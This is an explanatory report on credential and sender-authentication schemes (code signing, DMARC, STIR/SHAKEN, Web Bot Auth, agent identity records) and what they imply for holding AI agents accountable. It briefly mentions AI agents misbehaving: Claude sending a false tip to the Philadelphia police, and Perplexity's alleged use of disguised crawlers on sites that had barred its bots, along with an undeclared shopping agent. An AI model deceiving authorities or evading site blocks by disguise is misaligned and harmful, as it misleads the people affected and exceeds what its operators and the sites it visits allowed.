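Sometimes an authority cannot revoke a certificate it issued. It has to sign its list of revoked certificates, and Windows normally expects it to use the same key that signed the certificates themselves. Once the authority's own certificate for that key expires, it may have to destroy the key. Zhao and colleagues call certificates that can no longer be revoked "ghost certificates" and found that 3,789 of the abused, unrevoked certificates fit this description. A scheme for agents would need to settle who can cancel a credential after its issuer closes or changes its keys.

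Website certificates have an extra safeguard called Certificate Transparency. Authorities submit new certificates to logs that anyone can search, and major browsers reject certificates without proof of logging. A bank can then search the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested. When Carroll disputed a claim that Comodo had revoked his certificate promptly, he linked to the certificate's public record and said the revocation had taken at least four months.

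Code signing has no equivalent that covers all certificates. Kim and colleagues suggested that signing tools tell a certificate's owner about every program signed with it, which would alert the victim of a stolen key. That might not help if criminals obtained the certificate themselves, through impersonation or a shell company. For those cases, the researchers proposed a log of each signed program's hash and certificate, which third parties could check for abuse.

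As a last resort, browser and operating system makers can stop trusting a certificate authority. They did this to WoSign and its subsidiary StartCom after Mozilla found in 2016 that WoSign had backdated certificates. Unlike TRUSTe, authorities have this threat as a reason to be careful. But StartCom later closed and stopped publishing revocations, so nobody can now revoke the abused signing certificates it left behind.

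### Google's identity rule for Android developers

Android has always required developers to sign their apps, but they could make their own certificates without proving who they were. The signature mainly showed that an update came from the same source as the original app. Google now wants to connect apps to verified identities to "remove the cover of anonymity from bad actors", according to its *Android developer verification timeline*.

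Google's new rule requires developers to verify their identity with the company and register their apps before certified Android devices, which come with Google's services, will install those apps in the normal way. The open-source app catalogue F-Droid estimates that certified devices make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

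Google set 30 September 2026 as the start date for enforcing Android developer verification in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Help Net Security's *Google sets timeline for Android developer verification enforcement* reports that the first phase covers seven app stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store. Google plans to extend the rule in 2027 to all apps on certified devices worldwide.

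Independent developers objected that they would need Google's approval even if they never used its store. F-Droid argued in 2025 that it could not make the developers of the apps in its catalogue register, and that if it registered the apps itself, it would in effect be taking them over. A developer who writes software for political activists may also have good reasons not to give a large company an identity document.

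Google partly accommodated these critics. Its *Android developer verification* lists special accounts for limited distribution and an "advanced flow" for power users, both planned for August 2026. The advanced flow leaves anonymous developers a way to distribute apps, although a scammer might also be able to talk a victim through it.

By June 2026 developers had registered millions of apps, according to Google (2026). These apps accounted for nearly all installs from Google Play and a large majority of installs from elsewhere. The figures are weak evidence about safety, especially because Google Play registers 99% of its apps automatically. Two months of enforcement is also too little to show whether malware has declined. The first phase covers only stores that could already remove harmful apps, so the more important test will come in 2027, when the rule extends to apps that people download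 from websites.

Google is both the issuer and the gatekeeper, so a dishonest developer can't turn to a laxer issuer, as Fox Tempest tried to do. An honest developer whom Google wrongly rejects also has no alternative. The rule does not stop a verified developer from renting out an account. If such accounts go on sale, their price will roughly indicate how much harder the rule has made it to publish malware anonymously.

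## Sender checks for email and phone calls

Anyone can type any address into the From line of an email, and for decades callers could do much the same with the number on a phone's display. Engineers developed similar remedies for both problems, in which the sending side attaches evidence that it may use the address or number and the receiving side checks that evidence. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft made the email checks compulsory for large senders by rejecting mail that failed them, though no law required this. For calls, Congress passed a statute in 2019 that required American phone companies to adopt the checks. An AI agent that sends emails or makes calls on someone's behalf goes through the same checks as everyone else.

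### One email, three checks

Suppose a bookshop that owns the domain name oakbooks.example hires a mailing company to send its newsletter, and one copy goes to a Gmail user. The message carries two sender addresses. Mail servers use the envelope address, for instance to return mail they cannot deliver, while the reader sees only the From address. The basic design of email does not require the two to match.

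Gmail can begin with the Sender Policy Framework (SPF). A domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send mail for it, in the same public records that browsers use to find websites. Gmail checks whether the list for the domain in the envelope address includes the server that delivered the newsletter. If somebody forwards the newsletter from another account, this check can fail because the forwarding server isn't on the list.

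With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the mailing company's server digitally signs an email's text and some of its headers with a private key. The signature names a domain, and Gmail fetches the public key from that domain's records to check it. The signature usually stays valid when the email is forwarded, but not if, say, a mailing list adds a footer to the text.

A scammer could pass both checks and still impersonate the bookshop. He would set up SPF and DKIM for a domain of his own and write the bookshop's address in the From line, which neither check covers. Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) closes this gap. As Herr and Levine (2026) explain in the current version of the standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the domain that passed SPF or DKIM must also match, or "align" with, the domain in the From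 address:

DMARC pass = (SPF passes and its domain aligns) or (DKIM passes and its domain aligns)

The bookshop chooses between strict and relaxed alignment. Strict alignment requires the two domains to be identical, while relaxed alignment also lets news.oakbooks.example match oakbooks.example, because one organisation controls both.

The bookshop also publishes a policy for mail that fails the checks. With "none" it expresses no preference, with "quarantine" it asks receivers to treat the message as suspicious, and with "reject" it asks them to refuse it. Gmail can ignore these requests, which is useful because some legitimate mail fails. The bookshop can also request regular reports, which may show that someone is misusing its name or that its own mailing company has made a mistake.

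A pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised its use. Herr and Levine stress that it implies no judgement about the message or the owner. DMARC doesn't cover lookalike domains, so a scammer who registers oak-books.example can pass every check with that domain. DMARC also doesn't cover the display name, the free-text label that many email programs show in place of the address.

No issuer checks anyone's identity. The designers wanted a system that could work across the whole internet without third parties or prior agreements. The system they built does this, but it ties a message only to a domain, so an investigator who wants a person's name still depends on the domain's ownership record.

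### Rules for bulk senders

In 2022 Google began requiring some form of authentication for mail sent to Gmail addresses, and the number of unauthenticated messages that users received fell by 75%, according to its *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo introduced stricter rules for bulk senders. Google's rules apply to anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

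Bulk senders had to authenticate their mail and publish a DMARC policy, but a policy of "none" was enough. Google also required a one-click way to unsubscribe from marketing messages. A sender whose spam complaint rate exceeds 0.3% loses access to Google's help with delivery problems. The unsubscribe and spam complaint rules address senders' conduct rather than their identity.

Google gave senders time to adapt. It first returned temporary errors for failing mail, then rejected some of it, and delayed enforcing the DMARC requirement until at least June 2024. In November 2025 it increased both temporary and permanent rejections.

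Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* sets the same threshold of 5,000 emails a day for Outlook.com from 5 May 2025. SPF and DKIM must both pass, and at least one must align with the From domain, according to Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com*. Microsoft had planned to put failing mail in the junk folder but decided to reject it, according to the announcement quoted in Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails*. One reason was that senders and recipients would not know why a message had ended up in junk.

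Senders responded quickly. According to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, Google reported in October 2024 that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users had fallen by 65%, or 265 billion fewer that year, and that 50% more bulk senders were following good security practice. Valimail, which sells email authentication, counted 2.5 million domains that first set up authentication or a DMARC policy in the first sixty days of 2024.

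The new rules probably explain this rush. But the figures measure compliance, and scams that used to arrive without authentication may now have it.

A government order has produced an equally fast change, though on a much smaller scale. In 2017 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to adopt all three checks and set their DMARC policies to "reject" within a year. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that DMARC adoption among these agencies rose from about 14% to over 91% in 18 months, and later passed 99%. The order applied only to a short list of organisations that the government already controlled, and it required the strictest policy, whereas Google accepted the weakest.

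The strictest policy is still rare elsewhere. BetaNews' *Less than eight percent of top domains implement the toughest DMARC protection* reports on a survey in which 52.2% of leading domains had no DMARC record. The survey also found that the share of phishing emails getting through in the United States fell from 68.8% in 2023 to 14.2%, and it linked such falls to national mandates. That explanation is doubtful for the United States, because the 2017 order covered only federal agencies and predates the drop by six years. The Gmail and Yahoo rules fit the timing better, but they apply everywhere, so they can't explain why some countries improved more than others.

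### Spammers authenticate too

Kulawiec (2025), in a post to a network operators' mailing list titled *SPF/DKIM/DMARC et.al*, recalls that when SPF first appeared, its home page carried the claim that it had solved spam as a technical problem. He says spammers soon became by far its largest group of early adopters. He gives no count, but spammers had an obvious incentive. A spammer who owns a domain can publish an SPF list as easily as any other domain owner, and mail filters may treat authenticated messages more favorably.

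Recent measurements show how little authentication reveals about intent. TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) gives these figures for messages that the internet company Cloudflare scanned:

| Share of messages | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed DMARC | 87.5% | 89.3% |
| Came from a domain with no DMARC policy | 6.5% | 5.3% |
| Spam | 7.4% | 4.5% |
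| Malicious | 5.4% | 10.7% |

Authentication improved slightly while the malicious share doubled, so a high pass rate can go along with a lot of malicious mail. The table doesn't show that authentication made anything worse, because the malicious share swings widely from quarter to quarter and better detection could explain some of the rise.

In 2024 the security company Darktrace found that 62% of 17.8 million phishing emails had passed DMARC, according to Security Magazine's *62% of phishing emails can bypass DMARC verification checks* (2024). For 2025 the figure was 70% of more than 32 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Darktrace Flags 32 Million Phishing Emails in 2025 as Identity Attacks Intensify*. The word "bypass" in the first title is slightly misleading, since the messages met the standard's requirements. The percentages may be too high for phishing in general, because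 other filters could have removed many forged messages before Darktrace saw them.

About 5% of the 2025 phishing emails, or 1.6 million, came from newly created domains. Even if they all passed DMARC, they would make up only about 7% of the phishing emails that passed. The rest came from older domains, which presumably include those of hacked business accounts and ordinary email services. An email sent from a hacked account passes DMARC because it comes from the victim's real domain.

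The bulk rules also don't cover senders who cause harm with only a few messages. MJ Rathbun's operator could have stayed anonymous while giving the agent a domain that passed all three checks, and the agent would have sent far too little mail to reach the 5,000-message threshold.

### Who may sign a phone call

The American scheme for calls is STIR/SHAKEN. STIR (Secure Telephone Identity Revisited) is a set of internet protocols for proving that a caller may use a number, and SHAKEN is the phone industry's specification for applying them. The industry set up the framework in 2018, along with the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority to run it, according to the authority's annual report (STI-GA, 2026).

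Congress made caller ID authentication compulsory with the TRACED Act of 2019, which, according to Trusty (2026), a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), called for its "speedy implementation". The FCC, which regulates American phone companies, enforced the requirement from 30 June 2021, and Canada's regulator required authentication from that November, according to *Robocalls* (2026). The American law let the FCC give some carriers extra time.

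A caller's phone company signs calls on the caller's behalf, and it needs a certificate to do so. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a notice that proposes tighter rules, describes how a carrier gets one. The carrier must have a current revenue form on file, a company code and an entry in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, where carriers describe what they do to prevent illegal calls. An administrator then gives it a token, which it uses to get a certificate from one of 11 approved certification authorities. More than 1,900 companies held this authorisation by the end of 2025. They pay from $450 a year for the smallest companies to $97,500 for the largest.

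The FCC notes that none of these steps establishes whether the company is a legitimate business. A shell company could in principle meet the requirements.

When a customer makes a call, the carrier signs a short record that contains the caller's number, the carrier's own name and one of three attestation levels:

| Level | What the signing carrier asserts |
|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call on the network, can identify its customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number |
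| B (partial) | It put the call on the network and can identify its customer, but has not verified the link to the number |
| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the caller, for example because the call came from abroad, or it cannot meet the conditions for A or B |

The record travels with the call. The receiving carrier fetches the signer's public key, checks the signature, and compares the signed number with the number it is about to display. It can then feed the result into software that can block the call or label it as likely spam.

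This check proves that a particular carrier signed a particular number at a particular attestation level. It can't show whether the carrier knows its customer, so the attestation rests on the carrier's word, as *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) points out. The paper proposes that the receiving side instead issue a challenge to test whether the displayed number is genuine, and it demonstrates this method on both older phone networks and internet ones.

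An A-level attestation doesn't identify the caller to the person who answers the phone, either. In October 2025 the FCC proposed that carriers also give people an accurate caller name.

### Where the signature gets lost

Suppose a clinic calls a patient to move an appointment. The phone company that gave the clinic its number signs the call with an A and passes it over an internet connection to a long-distance carrier. The long-distance carrier hands the call to a regional carrier through an older circuit that predates internet calling. STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet connections, and the old circuit can't carry the signed record, so the regional carrier receives the clinic's number without the signature.

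The regional carrier may then pass the call on unsigned or sign it again. If it signs, it can give the call only a C, because it has no relationship with the clinic. The new signature names the regional carrier, so the patient's mobile company can no longer see where the call began. A routine call from a clinic could therefore look more suspicious than a scam call signed with an A.

Some of the loss may be deliberate. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025), TransNexus, which sells call authentication software, says it suspects that some signing companies route calls over old circuits to remove their names from the calls.

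Losses of this kind help explain why only 54.8% of calls arrived signed in August 2026, five years after the deadline. That was the highest share yet, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which uses data from hundreds of carriers. The share that arrived with an A was 33.8%, up from 28.2% the previous November.

Signing is much more common among the largest carriers. TNS (2025), a company that analyses calls for carriers, found that they signed 86% of the traffic between them, while the share of signed calls between smaller carriers fell by nearly 25% in 2024. TNS partly blames smaller carriers' old circuits, which robocallers have exploited.

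One fix would be to send the signed record separately over the internet, so that the receiving carrier could collect it even if the call itself travelled over an old circuit. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) describes this approach. The FCC has told carriers with old networks either to upgrade them or to work on a solution of this kind, but *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) criticized the rules for not specifying which solution.

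### How much an A is worth

In the August 2026 data, robocalls made up 1.6% of calls with an A, 3.8% of calls with a B and 7.8% of calls with a C, compared with 3.2% of all calls. An A is therefore modest evidence in a caller's favour, unlike the TRUSTe seals that Edelman studied, which appeared more often on untrustworthy sites.

These figures also give the share of robocalls that arrive with an A. Let R mean that a call is a robocall and A that it has an A-level attestation. By Bayes' rule:

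P(A | R) = P(R | A) × P(A) / P(R) = 0.016 × 0.338 / 0.032 ≈ 0.17

In TransNexus's data, about one robocall in six had an A, the highest attestation. The FCC's notice cites a much higher figure, 48% of illegal calls, from Numeracle, a company that verifies business callers. The two companies counted different calls, and many of the robocalls that reach TransNexus's customers are unsigned. Among signed robocalls alone, the TransNexus figures imply that roughly 40% had an A, which is closer to Numeracle's estimate.

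Carriers also vary widely around this average. TransNexus found that the ten signing companies with the highest percentages of robocalls had given an A to 71% of the calls they signed. An analysis by the American Bankers Association, which the FCC also quotes, covered 12,900 calls that illegally used the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half of those calls had an A or a B.

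TNS examined calls from invalid numbers, which should never get an A attestation because no customer can have a verified right to use them. In the first half of 2025, some top carriers gave an A to about 8% of these calls, and smaller carriers gave an A to 57%.

A phone company can give a call an undeserved A without being dishonest. A business often gets its numbers from one company and makes its calls through another, which then doesn't know directly whether the numbers belong to the business. Calls may also come through one or more resellers, so the company that signs them knows only the last reseller. The FCC calls this the "knowledge gap". A company that runs AI agents for other companies' customers would have the same problem if it had to vouch for the people behind the agents.

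Numeracle told the FCC that carriers are paid for the volume of traffic they originate, whether or not it is honest. Certificate authorities that charge for each certificate have a similar incentive, but carriers keep earning as long as the calls continue.

### The New Hampshire calls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It told them not to vote in the primary. Political consultant Steve Kramer arranged the call with an acquaintance's help, publicly available software and $150, according to an FCC commissioner's statement.

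Kramer, who was working for Dean Phillips's presidential campaign, wrote the script and chose the number that would appear on voters' phones. The number belonged to a well-known local political operative who was not involved in the scheme, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Kramer hired Life Corporation, a political marketing firm in Texas, which sent the calls through a carrier called Lingo Telecom, CyberScoop reports. Lingo told the FCC that it had carried 3,978 of the calls, while the authorities put the total at about 9,581.

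Lingo signed the calls with an A attestation. It had not independently checked whether Life Corporation's customers could use the number, according to Baker Botts' *Lingo Telecom Enters Consent Decree Over Use of AI*. Instead, Lingo had accepted its customer's assurance that the numbers were legitimate. The FCC (2024) said the false attestation made other carriers less likely to detect the calls as possible fakes. The authentication scheme may therefore have left the voters who received the calls worse off than if there had been no scheme.

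The FCC proposed fining Lingo $2 million in May 2024 and settled for $1 million that August, about $250 for each call Lingo reported carrying. In the consent decree, the FCC (2024) explained that false attestations damage the whole framework, whoever the caller is.

Lingo also agreed to new rules, listed in Telecompetitor's *FCC Settles Robocall Case for $1M*. It may now give an A only to calls from numbers it supplied. It must use independent records to confirm the identity and line of business of each customer and upstream carrier. It may carry traffic only from carriers that have strong robocall defences and answer requests to trace calls.

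The FCC also took action against Kramer and held that he had initiated the calls, even though other companies had placed them. His case shows that a delegation chain can be traced to the responsible person when each company in it knows its customer. Lingo dealt with Life Corporation, which dealt with Kramer. The signature could identify only Lingo, and the number Lingo had vouched for pointed to an innocent person.

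### Disconnecting carriers

Besides fining individual carriers, the FCC can remove carriers from the Robocall Mitigation Database. American carriers may accept calls only from companies in the database, so removal effectively cuts a company off from the country's phone network, as *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database* (2025) explains.

On 6 August 2025 the FCC removed 185 companies from its Robocall Mitigation Database for failing to update their robocall plans and certifications by a February 2024 deadline, according to TLP's *FCC’s Enforcement Bureau Releases Order Removing 185 Companies from RMD* (2025). The FCC had warned more than 2,400 companies about deficient entries in December 2024. On 25 August 2025 the agency removed over 1,200 more for failing to keep accurate certifications, according to the FCC (2025). Other carriers had two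 business days to stop taking their calls.

TransNexus' *FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs* (2025) estimates that the two rounds removed 13.7% of the database's entries. That implies there were roughly 10,100 entries beforehand, yet the FCC counted 10,872 companies in the database in April 2026. The two counts may not be quite comparable, but the removals evidently did not shrink the industry for long.

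The removals also had little effect on who could sign calls. STI-GA compared the FCC's initial list of deficient companies with its own records and found only 52 that might be removed from the signing scheme. By the end of 2025, just seven companies had faced losing their tokens because the FCC had deleted their entries. Some companies had quickly filed new entries that met the rules, and others had a second entry under the name of an owner or affiliate.

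More than 550 new companies joined the scheme in 2025, many because the FCC had ordered carriers to sign with their own certificates instead of another company's. This was an improvement because a signature now identifies the company responsible for the attestation.

Missing paperwork does not reliably show which carriers help scammers. ZipDX, a conferencing company that studies robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed. Reliably shutting out those 25 might achieve more than removing 1,400 companies for bad filings, provided the 25 did not return under new names.

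STI-GA can revoke companies' tokens, but it has mostly used this power to collect fees and data. In 2025 its administrator revoked the tokens of 99 companies for unpaid fees and another 99 for missing revenue data, and later reinstated 60 of them. According to the FCC, STI-GA has never permanently revoked a token on its own initiative for a false attestation. STI-GA says the companies it challenged corrected the problem. It has revoked tokens after FCC enforcement.

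In May 2026 the FCC proposed much stricter checks. Carriers would have to learn who owns and runs any company that sends them calls, obtain copies of identity documents, and get a real business address. They could not accept a post office box, which was acceptable in a domain ownership record. STI-GA would have to make similar checks before giving out tokens. Companies that serve callers directly, including resellers, would have to choose the attestation level themselves, and carriers could no longer accept unsigned calls over internet connections.

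### What gatekeepers and the law achieved

The mailbox companies could act alone because a few of them serve so many people that no business wants to lose access to their users. Card networks have similar power over payments. The mailbox companies could also increase the pressure on senders gradually, since a sender whose newsletter bounces can fix its settings and try again.

No phone company could easily have done the same. Even now, a carrier that blocked every unsigned call would lose nearly half of its incoming calls, including some from clinics and schools, and its customers would blame it for the missed calls. A carrier also gains little from signing its calls if other carriers lose the signatures along the way. The TRACED Act helped by requiring competing carriers to adopt call signing at about the same time. But the law could not replace old circuits, and the FCC's extensions and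 exemptions left further gaps.

More distinctively, the statute gave the authorities someone to punish. Google can reject a scammer's email but can't fine the company that hosts his domain, whereas the FCC could make Lingo pay $1 million and change how it checked customers. STI-GA also says signatures speed up tracing a call to the carrier that originated it. An agent scheme that copied only the email model would let websites turn agents away but would not let anyone fine a careless operator.

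It is harder to show that either scheme has reduced fraud. In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* describes the 906,622 informal robocall complaints the FCC received from 2020 to 2024 as a significant decrease. People may complain less because they receive fewer illegal calls, because software blocks more of them, or because they have given up complaining. *Robocalls*, by contrast, cites research into why STIR/SHAKEN failed to reduce robocalls.

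Better enforcement would reduce false attestations, but a scammer can also get an accurate one. If he rents a phone number in his company's name and uses it to sell worthless insurance, his carrier can correctly give his calls an A attestation. An email from his own domain can likewise correctly pass DMARC. He passes both checks because they test only whether he is authorized to use the number or domain.

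A verified identity is more useful when the receiver keeps a record of its holder's behaviour. Herr and Levine note that DMARC lets a mail company judge messages by their domain's reputation, because the company knows that the domain's owner authorised them. Google's 0.3% complaint limit is one example. The designers of STIR/SHAKEN likewise expected carriers to acquire reputations from the calls they signed.

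Reputation deters people only if they have something to lose by starting again. A spammer can abandon a domain that cost a few dollars, and some carriers filed again after the FCC struck them off. Websites that accept agent credentials will have to decide how far to trust new ones. If they trust new credentials fully, offenders can keep replacing theirs, but if they demand a long record, honest newcomers will struggle to get started.

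## Signed web requests and agent names built on domains

Web Bot Auth lets an AI agent sign its requests for web pages, much as a mail server can sign an email on behalf of a domain. The agent's operator publishes a key on its own domain, and each website uses the key to check the signatures. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing the method. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the version that the group had adopted by September 2026. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which filters and delivers traffic for other companies' websites, and Major works for Google.

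Web Bot Auth is an unfinished standard. According to the charter in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the working group planned to send its main specifications to the IETF's steering group by April 2026, but Meunier and Major's draft was still with the working group on 1 September.

The group is trying to replace some weak ways of recognising bots, the programs that visit websites automatically. At a July 2025 meeting, Mark Nottingham of Cloudflare said that 30% of traffic came from neither humans nor browsers, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). Sites recognise these visitors mainly by the User-Agent, a line of text in which a program names itself, and by the network address a request comes from. Any program can put another bot's name in the User-Agent. Network addresses are harder to fake, but cloud companies rent them to many customers. An operator that wants its own block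 of addresses has to buy it and check whether earlier users gave it a bad reputation.

### One signed request

Suppose a travel company called Wayfare runs an agent that looks up hotel rooms for its customers. Wayfare creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a file called the key directory on its domain, wayfare.example. The file has the same path on every domain, so any website can find it.

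A customer asks for a room in Lisbon, and the agent sends a hotel's website this request (the long values are shortened):

```
GET /rooms/lisbon HTTP/1.1
Host: hotel.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://wayfare.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1796428800; expires=1796429100;
    keyid="kX3v..."; nonce="q81f..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
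Signature: sig=:mZ0c...:
```

The first two lines ask for a page, as any browser would. Signature-Agent shows where the hotel can find Wayfare's keys. Signature-Input lists what the agent signed: the method (GET, which means reading a page), the hotel's domain, the path of the page, and the Signature-Agent line itself. It also gives the signature's creation and expiry times, in seconds since the start of 1970. Here they are five minutes apart. The keyid is a fingerprint of the public key, and the nonce is a value the agent uses only once. The last line contains the signature.

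The hotel's server fetches the directory from wayfare.example, picks the key that matches the fingerprint and checks the signature. It can save the directory to avoid fetching it for every request. If the directory won't load and the server has no saved copy, the server must not attribute the request to Wayfare. But Meunier and Major advise against treating such a request as a fake, because Wayfare may just be having an outage.

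At the working group's November 2025 meeting, Jonathan Hoyland pointed out that anyone can publish someone else's public key on their own site. Under the current draft, a rival who copied Wayfare's key would gain little, because the signed Signature-Agent line would still point to Wayfare. The draft also recommends that operators sign the directory with every key it lists, which the rival could not do.

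### Replay and stolen keys

Encryption hides signed requests from most outsiders, but companies that relay a website's traffic can often read them and could copy and resend them. The usual precautions against this include signing the date, the intended recipient and a nonce (a value used only once). Web Bot Auth requires the first two but makes the nonce optional. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours.

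The damage someone can do with a copied signature depends on what the agent signed. An agent must sign at least the site's domain and the Signature-Agent line. If a signature covers only these, someone could attach it to a request for any page on the same site until it expires. Wayfare's agent also signed the method and the path, so a copy would only work for the Lisbon page. The hotel could reject even that copy by checking its nonce against a record of those it had already seen.

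None of these options covers text that an agent submits, such as a message typed into a form. To protect that text, the operator has to add a hash of it to the request and sign the hash. The draft doesn't require this, because most automated requests only read pages and hashing would slow down the others. This makes sense for search engines, but it leaves a gap in accountability. If Claude had signed its false tip to the Philadelphia police with only the required parts, the signature would have linked Anthropic to a request to the police site, but not to the words in the tip.

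The draft gives operators no way to revoke a stolen key or warn sites about it. An operator can delete the key from its directory, but sites will keep accepting it until their saved copies expire, which could take a day with the settings in the draft's example.

Deleting old keys also causes a problem for investigators. Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip 72 days after the model sent it, and an operator might have replaced its keys by then. A site that wants to use signatures as evidence would need to save the public key with the request.

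### What the signature proves

The hotel learns that someone with a key published on wayfare.example signed certain parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that this does not show who operates the agent, whether it is benign, or whether it has permission to make the request. Reyzelman (2026) makes a similar point about purpose in *Intent, Not Identity*: a website can use an identity layer to learn who is making a request, but not to decide whether to allow it.

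The hotel also doesn't learn who wants the room. The working group's charter excludes user authentication, and the draft warns that a key tied to one person would make that person easy to track. Proving that a user gave permission requires a separate credential.

Sometimes a request carries more than one signature. In an example from the draft, a woman's agent works through a browser that another company runs on its servers. The agent signs the request, and the browser then adds its own signature, which also covers the agent's. The website can tell that the browser passed on a request the agent had signed, but not whether the agent had authorised the browser to act for it. The two signatures therefore don't establish a delegation chain.

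The main benefit to a website is that it can recognise an operator it has dealt with before and judge it by its record. An operator can change keys without losing that record, since its domain stays the same, but it can escape a bad record by moving to a new domain. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

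It would therefore have been little help with the agent MJ Rathbun, whose operator could have published a key on a domain as anonymous as the agent's account and blog.

The draft lets operators without their own domain publish a key on an ordinary page of someone else's website, such as a hosting platform's. The page's address then identifies the agent, but the platform doesn't vouch for the key or the customer who put it there.

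### Agent cards

*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes an agent card, a short file in which an operator describes its agent. The operator can list the agent's name, its purpose, the number of requests to expect, and contact details for sites that have a complaint. The operator can also state whether the agent acts at a user's request or crawls the web by itself. Guerreiro and Meunier work for Cloudflare, and Kirazci works for Amazon.

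The contact entry should give a reliable way to reach the operator, usually an email address. But a card can consist of any one entry, so an operator could publish only a logo.

Nobody has to check whether the details on a card are true. Guerreiro and colleagues expect that malicious operators may enter someone else's details. They require sites to verify any signature on a card, but a signature shows only which key signed it. Even a working email address proves little, as with contact details in domain records.

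The same draft describes registries, which are lists of cards that sites can consult. A registry can be as simple as a file on GitHub. Its operator could require proof of identity before listing an agent, but the draft doesn't make this mandatory. A registry can also notify sites when it removes an agent, which may be quicker than waiting for each site to check the list again.

### Names that outlast the agent

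Two other proposals give each agent a name under a domain. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* presents a draft open specification for names that combine a version number with a domain name, such as v1.0.0.payments.example.com. A registration authority registers the agent, and a public log records the registration, much as Certificate Transparency logs record website certificates. Anyone dealing with the agent can check that its name belongs to the domain, that its registration is current, and that it holds the right key. The service establishes identity and leaves each application to decide what the agent may do.

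Ihsanullah (2026), in *DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)*, focuses more on what happens after an agent shuts down. In his example, an agent signs a financial report, hands work to other agents and shuts down. Months later, an auditor wants to know who was responsible for the agent, which key it was using at the time, and whether anyone had already revoked its identity. The auditor can't learn this from ordinary domain records because they show only current information, and the domain may have changed owners.

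DNSid adds a short text record to the agent's domain name in DNS, the public system that email servers also use for SPF and DKIM. The record gives the domain of the "accountable entity", the person or organisation that answers for the agent. It also points to that entity's keys, the agent's keys, a page showing the agent's current status, and a log of the agent's history.

The log is append-only, so its keeper can add entries but can't alter old ones without detection. It records when the agent received its identity, changed keys, retired, or had its identity revoked. The accountable entity and the agent both sign the first entry, so an operator can't name an innocent company as the accountable entity without that company's key. A straw company could still sign willingly.

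### From the domain to a person

Ihsanullah requires the trail to end at the registrant of a domain, who must be a real person or organisation, not another agent. He acknowledges that identifying the registrant may take a request to the registrar or registry, or legal action. He thinks this benefits privacy, because an agent can work under its own name without revealing its owner to casual observers. DNSid doesn't assess whether the registrant is trustworthy.

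Web Bot Auth and Agent Name Service also link an agent only to a domain. Finding a person then depends on the domain's registration record, which is likely to be more reliable for a .dk name than for a .com one.

Many people will use agents that a large company hosts under its own domain. For these agents, DNSid treats the company as the accountable entity and relies on its internal records to show which user was behind an agent. DNSid does not require the company to disclose who that user was, whereas police can require a car leasing company to name its customer.

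Ihsanullah works for Identity Digital, which runs domain registries and launched DNSid in April 2026 (Identity Digital, 2026). His draft says accountability and privacy are strongest when each agent has a separately registered domain, although operators may also put agents under a domain they already own. Registries would gain business from the additional registrations. That doesn't make the advice wrong, but following it would be expensive for an operator with thousands of short-lived agents.

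Vint Cerf, who co-designed the protocol that connects the internet's networks, joined the scheme's advisory council in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*). But no IETF group had adopted the draft when Ihsanullah updated it in late June.

### Early adoption

It is hard to say how many operators sign their requests. Some did so before the working group adopted the current draft, since Meunier and Major note that existing deployments still send an older form of the Signature-Agent line. Their draft's history lists implementations in four programming languages, and Cloudflare runs a demonstration server.

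Large companies are interested. Cloudflare, the BBC, the hosting company Vercel, Google and OpenAI presented use cases at the July 2025 meeting that preceded the working group, according to a summary titled *webbotauth*. However, presenting a use case is a much smaller commitment than signing every request.

Security companies that filter traffic for websites could speed up adoption. A website can check signatures itself or leave this to such a company, which could turn the checks on for many customers at once. The company would also gain a lot of influence over which agents reach its customers' sites.

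### Perplexity's disputes with Cloudflare and Amazon

Perplexity makes an AI search engine and a browser called Comet. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused it of using disguised crawlers to read websites that had barred its declared bots. Perplexity rejected the accusation, but Cloudflare removed the company from its list of verified bots, which it could do without a court's permission.

Amazon took Perplexity to court over a tool in Comet that shops on Amazon's site for users and, Amazon complained, did not identify itself as an agent. Their public dispute began in November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026). A federal court ordered Perplexity to keep the tool off Amazon while the case continued.

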